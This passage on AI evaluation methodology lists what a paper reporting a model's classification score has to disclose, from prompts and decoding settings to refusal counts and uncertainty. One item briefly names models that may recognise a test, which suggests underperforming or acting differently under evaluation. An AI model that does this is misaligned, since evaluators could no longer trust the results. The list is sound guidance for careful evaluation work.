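Published work often omits details that can move a score by several points. In the survey that Verma cites, only about 36% of the papers that ran models locally and released no code named the software that ran them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduced draft guidance from the US standards institute with a full section on analysis and reporting, but the guidance is voluntary. A reader needs the following information to judge a classification score:

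- the claim that the score should support, and the readout chosen for it
- the exact model version, the provider or the software that ran it, and the numerical precision if known
- the full prompt as the model received it, including the chat template, worked examples in their order, and any prefilled words
- for next-token scoring, the scored position, the exact label tokens, any bias correction, and the total probability that the labels held
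- for generated text, the extractor and its version, the rules for normalising answers, and its agreement with human readers on a sample of stated size
- the temperature, number of samples, token limit, stopping rule and reasoning setting
- for a direct answer, whether the evaluator requested or forced it, and how many answers ran long
- separate counts of truncated, unparsed and refused replies, how the score treated each, and the lowest and highest accuracy they allow
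- the four item-by-item counts for a second readout, where one was available
- how many prompts, readouts and settings the evaluator tried, and whether the final items played any part in the choice
- the number of items and the uncertainty of the score, for which NIST's report AI 800-3 (2026) offers statistical models that also estimate the difficulty of each item
- for a claim that a capability is absent, the state of the safeguards, the elicitation attempted, the results on control questions, and any sign that the model recognised the test
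- where others can find the saved replies and item-level scores, or why the evaluator can't release them
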